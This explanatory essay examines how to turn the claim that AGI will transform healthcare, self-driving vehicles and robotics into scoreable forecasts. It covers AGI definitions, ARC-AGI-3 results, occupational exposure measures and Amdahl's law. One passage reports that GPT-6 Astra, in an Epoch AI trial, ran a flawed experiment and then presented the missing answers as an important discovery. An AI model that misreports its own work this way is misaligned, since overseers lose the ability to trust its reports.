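# Predicting which sectors an AGI-level advance would transform first: healthcare, self-driving vehicles and robotics

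## The claim, its terms, and how to state it so that it can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people across most kinds of mental work. Researchers disagree about the exact definition and about when such a system will exist, but forecasts of its economic effects are already common, and many single out healthcare, self-driving vehicles and robotics. The claim is roughly that machines do not yet reason well enough for the difficult work in these sectors, so a fundamental advance in reasoning would speed all of them up. A hospital board or an investor who wants to act on the claim needs to know which sector would change first, by how much, and how to check afterwards whether the forecast came true.

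### Who makes the claim, and what it combines

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a fairly complete version of the claim in its briefing *AGI*. It writes that AGI "could greatly increase the intellectual labor available" for healthcare and medical research, and it lists clinical diagnosis and drug discovery among the tasks AGI could automate. METR also thinks AGI might lead to robots capable of virtually all physical work, especially if AI systems take over part of robotics research.

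In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests that AI could contribute to enormous advances in biology and neuroscience. He adds that a powerful AI without a body could take control of existing robots, including self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research. The remark about cars comes in a passage on AI systems turning against people and concerns cars that already drive themselves, so it doesn't support the common claim, which requires AI to make cars drive better. On healthcare alone, Revell (2026), in *How AI could redefine healthcare by the end of the decade*, reported a forecast from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, that AI will reshape the sector through personalised medicine, gene therapy and diagnostics.

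None of these statements includes a number. They also combine two claims that are easy to confuse. The limiting-factor claim is that reasoning is what limits these sectors. The speed claim is that once better reasoning is available, the results will show quickly. Either can be true while the other is false. Suppose an AI system designs in a week a drug that would have taken chemists a year. Reasoning did limit the design work, but patients will see no difference until the trials are over. Or suppose a hospital has long waits for scans because it owns too few scanners. An AI that reads each image instantly and perfectly will hardly shorten the queue, however fast the hospital installs it.

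The speed claim depends on the difference between invention and diffusion, which is the spread of a working technology through the firms and people who could use it. If an AI finds a new way to attack a disease, that is an invention. Its diffusion requires thousands of clinics to change how they work, and the pace depends on budgets, training, law and habit. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, argues that even with no financial crash and no moratorium, people would need many years to learn how to reorganise the world around superhuman AI. It quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, "the human bottlenecks are slow." That judgement is about humanity in general, but a sector forecast needs a rate for the specific sector, because there is no reason to expect the same rate in a call centre and an operating theatre.

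Amodei and METR both allow for delay. Amodei says the response time of the physical world may limit even a very fast AI, and METR says the effect on jobs depends on adoption rates and regulatory barriers. So the more careful proponents make a weaker claim than the popular one, particularly about speed.

A general-purpose model is a large AI model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, trained for many kinds of task. Reasoning means working through intermediate steps to an answer the model has not memorised, such as finding out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trying moves, or tracing a fault through a long program. The claim is about gains in this general reasoning. A program trained only to read mammograms may help healthcare a great deal, but its success is not evidence that a lack of general reasoning was holding healthcare back.

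### What people mean by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work"; METR quotes this as one of several rival definitions. Amodei avoids the term and instead describes "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote employee could, and works alone on a task for days or weeks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a more technical definition, which adds conditions on price and on who decides. It reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey, from April and May 2026, of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records.

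| | OpenAI's charter | Amodei's "powerful AI" | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Humans, at most economically valuable work | Nobel Prize winners, in most relevant fields | A 90th-percentile professional, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Physical work | Counts, if it has economic value | No body, but can operate robots and laboratory equipment | Does not count |
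| Price and speed | No condition | Roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies | At most five times the cost of the same human labour |
| Who decides | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | More than half of the institute's panel |

OpenAI doesn't specify whether "most" means most jobs, most hours or most wages. Amodei requires the most ability but sets no limit on price, so a system that was extremely expensive to run would still qualify. Because the institute's definition uses the word "every", a single occupation that doesn't meet the standard is enough to rule out AGI. That may partly explain why its median expert, assuming AGI comes this century, gave a date as late as 2050.

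Some definitions of AGI are useless for sector forecasts because they include the outcome being forecast. METR lists one that equates AGI with world economic growth of 10% a year and another that equates it with $100 billion in profits. Growth of 10% could hardly happen without changes in large sectors, so "AGI will transform the economy" would be close to true by definition. The definition in OpenAI's charter has a milder form of this problem. Nursing, driving and warehouse work are all economically valuable, and a system that outperformed people at most such work would have gone a long way towards transforming those sectors before anyone called it AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objects that the forecasting site Metaculus uses too strict a definition because it includes robotics, which lags, so a system could do remote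 office jobs and still fail. The review also finds the definition too loose, because it does not mention long projects or new scientific ideas and a system could pass while still being unable to do most remote jobs.

An AGI-level advance is a gain in general ability that lets one AI system match skilled people across most cognitive work. This is close to METR's working definition, AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. To test a claim about which sectors the advance would transform, we must define it as something that could happen while those sectors stay as they are, so the definition leaves out any change in robotics, self-driving vehicles or healthcare.

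### The reasoning gain of 2026

No AGI-level advance is beyond dispute yet, but a large step in that direction has already happened, and one benchmark shows its size. On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on problems new to them, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported scores under 1% for frontier models, the most capable models at the time.

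Of the later figures, the July score comes from the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* analyzes the September scores. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the foundation on the November figures.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models | under 1% | – |
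| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns measure different things. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it goes. The adapted setup uses two software features that OpenAI built for its own models. One carries the model's hidden reasoning over from one step to the next, and the other condenses long sessions. GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, 34 points more than the same model at maximum effort in the standard one. OpenAI had noticed the effect of these features in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol with both features on solved all six.

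Many news reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* partly corrects the site's own coverage on this point. A fair comparison uses scores from the same setup, and it still shows a jump from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. Scores from the adapted setup are also useful for a sector forecast. A hospital or a carmaker buys the model together with the software around it, so 100% is closer to what a customer gets, while 70.3% is better for tracking progress over time and comparing companies.

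Other evidence supports this. The leaderboard shows the adapted result for OpenAI's newest models. It also listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% in November and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, so one company's luck does not explain the gain. ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, has its own yearly contest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the previous round, records that every puzzle in the set had been solved by at least two untrained people. The best contest entry that year scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner reached 91.25% a year later. Some of the strongest entries ran on modest equipment. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, without internet access and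 with one to four graphics cards. The models have also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

The claim depends as much on reasoning being cheap as on its being good, and the price has also fallen. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra in about eleven weeks on a composite of many tests. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task.

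People disagree about how far GPT-6 Astra counts as the advance in the claim. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI by learning, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the real world has neither. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Consistent with that, Mowshowitz complained that the November version solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

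GPT-6 Astra is most safely described as a large reasoning gain that falls short of an undisputed AGI-level advance. That gain is enough to make the claim partly testable now. If weak reasoning was holding these sectors back, the parts of them that need only software and a subscription should begin to change in 2027, and it would count against the claim if they didn't. No new medicine could have completed its trials within three months of GPT-6 Astra, so the absence of new medicines is not evidence either way.

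### Making a forecast that someone can score

A good forecast is one that a stranger could mark right or wrong from public records, without asking the forecaster what he meant. Past forecasts are the best examples to learn from. The State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field, publishes predictions every autumn and grades them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists many of these, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 graded since 2018.

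1. Name the triggering advance. It should be an event with a date. "A model on general sale scores 70% in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3" happened in November 2026. "More than half of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agrees that AGI exists" has not happened. A forecaster who leaves the trigger vague can explain every disappointment by saying that the true advance has yet to come. If a clearly named trigger never occurs, the forecast is void, which is different from wrong.

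2. Split the sector into parts that can move separately. Marcus gives the reason in a second essay, Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, where he accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. He had in mind people who took impressive results from one model as a sign that the whole world had changed. The same slip is easy to make inside a sector. Finding a drug candidate, testing it in people and getting a doctor to prescribe it are all "healthcare", and a tenfold gain in the search for candidates may leave the other steps as slow as before.

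3. Choose an outcome measure and a threshold. In 2019 the State of AI editors predicted that self-driving technology would remain "largely at the R&D stage", which people could have argued about for ever, but they added that no company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. Waymo drove 1.45 million, Cruise 831,000 and Baidu 108,000, and that settled it. Their 2025 forecast that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery" from hypothesis to paper went worse. Several groups reported discoveries, nobody could agree whether they were significant, and the editors gave it a partial. The measure should also be a result that somebody outside the industry cares about, such as trips completed or patients treated. Investment and press releases measure enthusiasm.

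4. Set a date. In 2018 the editors expected positive trial results within a year for the first drug discovered with machine learning. It did not happen, and they recorded a miss. Without the date the same sentence could have stayed open for years and then passed for foresight.

5. Record the trend before the advance. A forecaster who skips this step will count growth that was coming anyway. What matters is a trend break, a change in the growth rate that the earlier trend does not explain.

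A little arithmetic shows how misleading a raw increase can be. Let $y_0$ be the value of the measure when the advance arrives and $g$ its yearly growth rate before that. If nothing changes, the value after $t$ years will be

$$y_t = y_0(1+g)^t.$$

Suppose driverless taxi rides were growing by 50% a year before the breakthrough. If that trend continued, there would be $1.5^2 = 2.25$ times as many rides after two years. So if rides only doubled in the two years after the breakthrough, their growth would have slowed.

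### Four deployment stages

Much confusion about AI in the physical economy comes from comparing a video in one place with a business in another. The outcome measure should therefore specify the deployment stage, meaning how far a use has progressed.

| Stage | What is happening | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The system does the task, in conditions that its makers chose | A test score, a video, a research paper |
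| Pilot | Real users or real sites take part, in limited numbers and for a limited time, with people standing by | A permit or contract, and a count of cases |
| Paid routine service | Customers pay for the work and rely on it day after day | Sales, volumes, and how often a person had to step in |
| Change visible across the sector | Costs, waiting times, deaths or output for the whole sector leave their earlier trend | Official or industry-wide statistics |

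Even a high score on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 is only a demonstration. The distinction companies blur most easily is between a pilot and a paid routine service, because a pilot can also have paying customers. A good way to tell them apart is the human help rate, which is how often a person must step in per ride, mile, task or case. If a company needs one supervisor for every robot, it has replaced one job with another, and this will be visible in its costs.

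A technology can be at different stages in different places and uses. The same vehicle can run a routine service in one city and be a demonstration in the next, so whether "self-driving cars have arrived" is true depends on the city. The time between stages also varies. A permit can take longer than the engineering, and a pilot can end with nothing following it.

### Rewriting "AGI will transform healthcare"

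As it stands, nobody could mark this sentence right or wrong. AGI has half a dozen meanings, healthcare is many kinds of work, and "transform" has no threshold. It has no date either. Taking GPT-6.2 Astra's result of 17 November 2026 as the trigger, a forecaster could replace it with statements like these:

1. In 2028, health services or insurers somewhere in the world pay for at least 100,000 breast-screening examinations in which an AI system reads the images and no radiologist does. The forecaster records the number for 2026 as the baseline.

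2. In 2029, the number of new drugs that enter their first trial in humans, according to public trial registries, is at least twice what the trend of 2016 to 2025 would give for that year.

3. From 2032 to 2034, the cancer death rate in the United States, adjusted for the ageing of the population, falls each year at least twice as fast as it fell on average between 2015 and 2025.

The numbers are illustrations, and a forecaster should set their own after looking up the baselines. Any of these forecasts can come true while another fails. The screening forecast is about a paid routine service, and it could fail even if the AI were flawless, because a regulator or an insurer may insist on a human reader. The drug forecast tests the limiting-factor claim for discovery, not whether the drugs work. The mortality forecast requires change across a sector and bears most directly on the speed claim.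 If the drug forecast has come true by 2035 and the mortality forecast has not, we will have learned something we could not have learned from the original sentence, which is that better reasoning removed a limit in the laboratory but a later obstacle, perhaps the trials or the biology, kept patients from benefiting in that time.

Each statement also needs a probability. A forecaster might give the screening forecast 50% and the mortality forecast 5%. A common way to score forecasts afterwards is the squared error $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. Scoring many forecasts this way discourages confident but vague claims, because $o$ has no value unless the statement is clear enough to judge.

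### "AGI 2027"

One of the nine open forecasts in the State of AI Report for 2026, published on 8 October, consists only of the words "AGI 2027." The forecasts around it are more specific. For example, a grader could at least begin to check the forecast that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without any upgrade to the model.

The bare version of the forecast specifies only a date. In Brockman's view, AGI had existed since September, so the forecast was already true when the editors published it. ARC Prize looked at the same model and declined to call it AGI. The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted in a late October article on Astra's two scores that the question was still open by the standard of OpenAI's charter, because OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. Whoever grades the forecast in 2027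 will have to pick a definition of AGI, and that choice may well decide the grade.

Borrowing the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would make the claim checkable: "By 31 December 2027, more than half of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agrees that a system on sale meets the institute's definition of AGI." People could then disagree about the claim's probability instead of its meaning. But this version would still forecast only the arrival of AGI. A panel that looks only at non-physical work could vote yes in a year when no hospital, taxi fleet or warehouse had changed.

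## Measuring how much of a sector's work better reasoning can do

Knowing how much of the work in hospitals, taxi fleets or warehouses is reasoning helps in forecasting what better reasoning would do for them. The usual estimate is exposure, the share of a job's or sector's tasks that an AI system could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A sector with almost no exposure can still gain from better reasoning, but only indirectly, for instance if AI systems design better machines for it.

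### From tasks to a score

Most exposure studies start from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor lists the tasks that make up each of about 900 occupations. Researchers rate every task for what a model could do, weight the ratings by the time each task takes, and add them up. If task $i$ takes $h_i$ hours and has a rating $r_i$ between 0 and 1, the exposure of the job is

$$E=\frac{\sum_i h_i r_i}{\sum_i h_i}.$$

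Summing over everybody who works in a sector gives the sector's exposure.

Eloundou and colleagues introduced a method in 2023 that became the model for later studies of language models. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could cut the time for a task by at least half. A task scored 1 if a text-only model could save that much time alone, 0.5 if it needed extra software, and 0 otherwise. On this basis, about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans instead compared what AI is good at with the abilities each occupation requires. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, uses the resulting index to list the most and least exposed occupations.

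The 2023 ratings are badly dated. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) points out that Eloundou's raters had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and could not see images, run code or use tools. Later researchers have rated the tasks again with newer models in mind or added data on real use. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) weighted Eloundou's ratings by what people ask Claude to do. The combined score predicts the US government's employment projections, which the original ratings alone do not. But a low score may now mean either that a model can't help with a job or that people in that job haven't tried it.

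### Why the measures disagree

Gimbel and colleagues (2026) compared seven leading exposure measures and found that the measures differ most on the most exposed occupations, which matter most for predicting which sector will change first. Some disagreement is natural because researchers build the measures from different inputs. *Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026), which compares seven measures with real use of Claude, lists human judgements, ratings by language models and patent filings among these inputs.

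But even with the same method, the scores depend on which model does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three frontier models identical tasks and the most widely used scoring rules. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement fell as low as 57%. One member of the team reports in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% across models. A statement such as "40% of healthcare work is exposed" therefore means little without the rater's name and date.

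Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga argue that most of the disagreement comes from combining separate questions into one number. They rate cognitive complexity, deployment difficulty and regulatory restriction separately, each from 0 to 4. They also split compound tasks. For example, "Diagnose and repair heating systems" becomes a diagnosis, which takes judgement but could be done at a screen, and a repair, which is simple to understand but has to be done by hand in an awkward place. Three models from different companies rated 23,850 such pieces of work, then read one another's reasoning and rated the disputed ones again. The percentages below are shares of all US working time.

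| Level | Cognitive complexity | Share | Deployment difficulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What to do is obvious | 6.4% | Purely digital | 48.9% |
| 1 | A manual could cover everything | 44.6% | Sensing or moving around, without handling objects | 14.8% |
| 2 | A manual helps, but the worker needs judgement | 42.7% | Handling objects in a workspace built for it | 16.2% |
| 3 | Only a specialist can do it | 6.3% | Handling objects in changing surroundings | 19.5% |
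| 4 | The result is new knowledge for others to use | 0.1% | Seeing, moving and handling at once, under time pressure | 0.6% |

The split shows a weakness in the older ratings. The simple rule that any task involving the physical world has no exposure matches GPT-4's "no exposure" ratings in the Eloundou study 81% of the time, and adding cognitive complexity to the rule doesn't improve the match. The best-known measure of exposure therefore largely recorded whether people do a task on a computer.

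If Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga are right, better machines for physical work would open up far more working hours than better reasoning would. They consider cognitive levels 0 to 2 already within reach of current models, and find that 40.2% of US working time goes on tasks at those levels that are purely digital and face no professional or legal barrier. A further leap in reasoning, up to specialist work and discovery, would add at most about four percentage points of purely digital work. Adding tasks that need only sensing or movement would raise the 40.2% to 50.5%, and handling objects in well-ordered workspaces would raise it to 65.3%.

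Hours are a poor guide to value, though. The few tasks at levels 3 and 4 include difficult diagnoses and medical research, where one good idea can matter more than thousands of routine hours. The line between judgement and specialist work is also unclear, and the three models initially placed 9% of all tasks on different sides of it.

Driving fits the scale badly. A task belongs at the highest deployment level if a five-second pause would cause failure, which is surely true of driving in traffic. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga describe that level as largely human-only, yet they cite the 450,000 paid rides that Waymo's driverless taxis provide each week as evidence of progress one level lower. General scales like this one are more useful for sorting thousands of occupations than for judging a particular case.

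In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) score 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and also for the harm a failure could do. They cap their automation index at 0.3 if a failure could lead to a serious lawsuit, and set it to zero if a failure could injure or kill someone. They chose these limits themselves, and the second is too strict, since driverless taxis carry paying passengers even though a driving error can kill. But their panel of 31 experts supports the general point. On activities where the models disagreed about the risk, the legal and management experts gave higher risk scores than the models or the technologists did.

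### RAND's alternative

A different approach is to grade how capable a sector's existing AI systems are. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation* (Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, does this with its AI Capabilities Framework. The report places AI in health care mainly at the lower levels. Most financial systems are also at those levels, although some in trading, risk management and customer service show signs of higher capability. Transportation has reached the lower levels and made some progress towards sustained autonomous operation.

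The RAND grades put transportation somewhat ahead of health care, although a general-purpose model can do far more of a doctor's job than a driver's. The two results are compatible because the grades include single-purpose systems, such as those built for driving. The grades are useful to a forecaster for describing the starting point, but they measure how advanced the systems are, not how much of the sector uses them. A sector could earn a high grade from one excellent system operating in two cities. The grades also date from September 2025, before the reasoning gain of 2026.

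### Testing models on the work itself

Researchers can give a model the work and have professionals judge the result, instead of asking raters what the model could do. The broadest such test, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment or writing up an insurance investigation. Experts then compare the model's work with a human professional's and say which is better, or call it a tie.

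| Test | Work | Average human time | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | At least as good as a professional's work | 74% of tasks (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 real freelance projects | 29 hours | At least as good as the paid freelancer's work | 15.8% of projects (Claude Fable 5) |
| Epoch AI's test | Tasks from its own office, 11 in the October round | – | Everything Epoch expects of an employee | No task (November 2026) |

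The GDPval figure comes from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro beat the professional on 60% of tasks and tied on 14%. The score predates GPT-6 Astra, so it almost certainly understates what current models can do. Brand and Burnham also object that each task comes with exactly the information needed, and the model never has to ask a client what they meant. That limitation applies to newer models' scores too. They think a model with a near-perfect score would shift office work towards delegating and checking, but wouldn't replace whole jobs. GDPval also covers only occupations with a lot of digital work, so it doesn't measure the work of drivers or warehouse pickers.

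The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks it is a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are so uneven and many tasks aren't worth the price of a top model (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Its own test covers biology, chip design and nine other fields where it expects the most impact. Comparing whole sectors requires GDPval's breadth, but SemiAnalysis makes a good point about price, which exposure scores usually ignore.

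Longer projects are harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance jobs, such as 3D models, videos and architectural drawings, and measures the share of its work that a paying client would accept. The best result is still low, but it rose from 2.5% of projects at launch to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

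Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set the most demanding standard by testing whether models could do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models tried 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup, averaged 65%.

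*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure from October. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about those models. Any supervisor would send such a report back, even if most of it was fine. Epoch's sample is tiny and comes from one office with high standards, so its scores don't carry over to a clinic. But the models did well when the task was clearly defined and badly when they had to judge for themselves what mattered, and that pattern probably does carry over.

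### A family doctor, a taxi driver and a warehouse picker

A small example with illustrative hours shows how exposure works and how much it depends on the definitions. Reasoning is any work that could be done at a screen or in conversation. Physical work needs a body or a machine on site. Accountable work is any act a person must answer for, such as signing a prescription.

| Hours per week | Reasoning | Physical | Accountable | Exposure |
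|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 22 | 8 | 10 | 55% |
| Taxi driver | 2 | 35 | 3 | 5% |
| Warehouse picker | 1 | 38 | 1 | 2.5% |

The doctor spends 22 of 40 hours taking histories, interpreting test results and writing notes. The driver spends two hours doing accounts and working out where to wait for customers, and the picker spends one hour sorting out wrong or missing items. If reasoning is rated 1 and everything else 0, the doctor's exposure is $22/40 = 55\%$.

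Suppose a clinic has two such doctors, three nurses at 25% exposure and one receptionist at 80%, all working the same hours. The clinic's exposure is $(2\times55+3\times25+80)/6 \approx 44\%$.

The zero for accountable work is arguably too low, because a model can prepare the decision that the doctor signs. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga argue that licensing rules mostly restrict who does a task and seldom restrict which tools they use. Rating those ten hours at 0.5 raises the doctor's exposure to 67.5%.

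The driver's score depends much more on what counts as "an AI system". The 5% figure assumes a general-purpose model. If the term includes a driving system that can handle 32 of the 35 physical hours, leaving only the luggage, exposure rises to 85%. The higher figure is right for judging whether AI could replace the driver. To judge whether better general reasoning will transform the sector, the lower figure is a better starting point, unless that reasoning also improves the driving system, which exposure scores can't show.

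### What happens to the rest of the job

Suppose an AI halves the doctor's reasoning time, freeing 11 hours a week. Her old workload now takes 29 hours, so she could see about 38% more patients. She could instead give each patient more time, or the clinic could employ fewer doctors, but exposure is 55% in all three cases.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans examines Amodei's remark in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." Gans thinks this can happen. A lawyer who no longer has to review documents can spend more time on strategy, and if the service gets better and cheaper, more people may want it. But if clients have no more legal work to offer, firms will need fewer lawyers.

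Which tasks disappear matters as much as how many. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so wages may rise while fewer people qualify. If it takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest and wages may fall. Employers can also reorganize the job, for example by having one person talk to patients and another supervise the AI. Gans therefore treats exposure as a guide to where to look. A forecaster must still find out whether the exposed tasks are central or peripheral, and whether lower prices would bring in more customers.

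People may keep doing a task for years after a model can do it. In computing and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that a language model could help with 94% of tasks, while people's use of Claude covers 33%. Use of other AI products accounts for some of the difference, but Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also notes that many occupations rank differently on exposure to AI than on use of it.

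Epoch's experience suggests that one reason is that an employee has to find and fix the mistakes in work that is 65% right, which can use up much of the time saved. The group has already handed over part of one job, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

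## Finding what limits a sector once reasoning is cheap

A clinic that saves its doctors 11 hours a week can see more patients only if it also has the rooms, nurses and equipment to treat them. If one of these is missing, it is the clinic's limiting factor, the thing that holds back output once reasoning is cheap. Exposure scores don't help identify it because they cover only the work AI could do, not what else the sector needs.

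### The marginal returns to intelligence

The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. Another pilot helps an air force a lot if it has planes to spare, but not at all if it has run out of planes. Amodei uses this example in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI could do. He suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking of any task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

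Amodei rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments takes time. He also rejects the idea that social obstacles and a lack of data already limit progress so strictly that more intelligence would add very little. He says he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster. The benefit of more intelligence therefore varies from task to task, and he lists five factors that can limit it.

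| Factor | Amodei's example | What might ease it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones | Laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them | Building a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
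| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, very far ahead | Better measuring tools in biology, but little for chaotic systems |
| Constraints from humans | Trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits | Better-run trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

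Amodei expects these factors to severely limit what AI can do at first, but he thinks it will find ways around more and more of them over time. This is why he forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. The human constraints are probably the hardest to forecast, because they can last for decades or end with a single vote. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fears have limited the effect of nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators, although all three technologies work well.

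He also describes signs that a field has high returns to intelligence. One is that the same few people make discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A third is that the successful projects are often small ones that nobody thought promising, so a lack of money did not hold the field back.

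These signs are useful, but hindsight makes them look better than they are. People remember the scrappy project that succeeded and forget the many that failed, and a discovery can seem overdue because we now know the answer. The signs also apply only to discovery, so a field could show all of them and still take decades to deliver anything to patients or passengers.

### How much faster the whole process becomes

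Suppose that reasoning takes up a share $s$ of the time a project lasts, and that AI makes the reasoning $k$ times faster. The other steps take as long as before, so the new duration is $(1-s)+s/k$ of the old one, and the whole project becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster.

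| Reasoning becomes | Whole project, if $s=0.3$ | Whole project, if $s=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.2 times faster | 1.7 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 1.4 times faster | 3.6 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 1.4 times faster | 4.8 times faster |
| Instant | 1.4 times faster | 5 times faster |

If reasoning takes 30% of the time, making it ten times faster achieves nearly all of the possible gain, and even a perfect model adds little after that. In general, if reasoning takes a share $s$ of the time, the overall speedup cannot exceed $1/(1-s)$. A forecaster who knows $s$ can therefore calculate the limit on a sector's speedup without knowing how good the models will become.

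The share $s$ is a share of elapsed time, while exposure is a share of working hours, so estimating $s$ requires knowing what causes each wait. A company building a small factory might spend two months on the design, four on getting a permit and 14 on construction. If the law prescribes a four-month consultation before the permit, only the design counts as reasoning, so $s=0.1$ and making reasoning ten times faster shortens the project from 20 months to 18.2. But if the application is waiting because too few officials are available to read it, faster reading would clear the queue. The wait then counts as reasoning too, so $s=0.3$ and the project takes 14.6 months.

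Better reasoning can also make the slow steps rarer. A laboratory that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. If the slow part of the project shrinks by a factor $m$, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)/m+s/k}$$

times faster. With $s=0.3$ and $k=10$, halving the number of experiments makes the project 2.6 times faster, a bigger gain than instant reasoning could give on its own. There is presumably a limit to this as well. Amodei thinks researchers will always have to repeat some experiments a certain number of times, because nobody can work out the results by logic.

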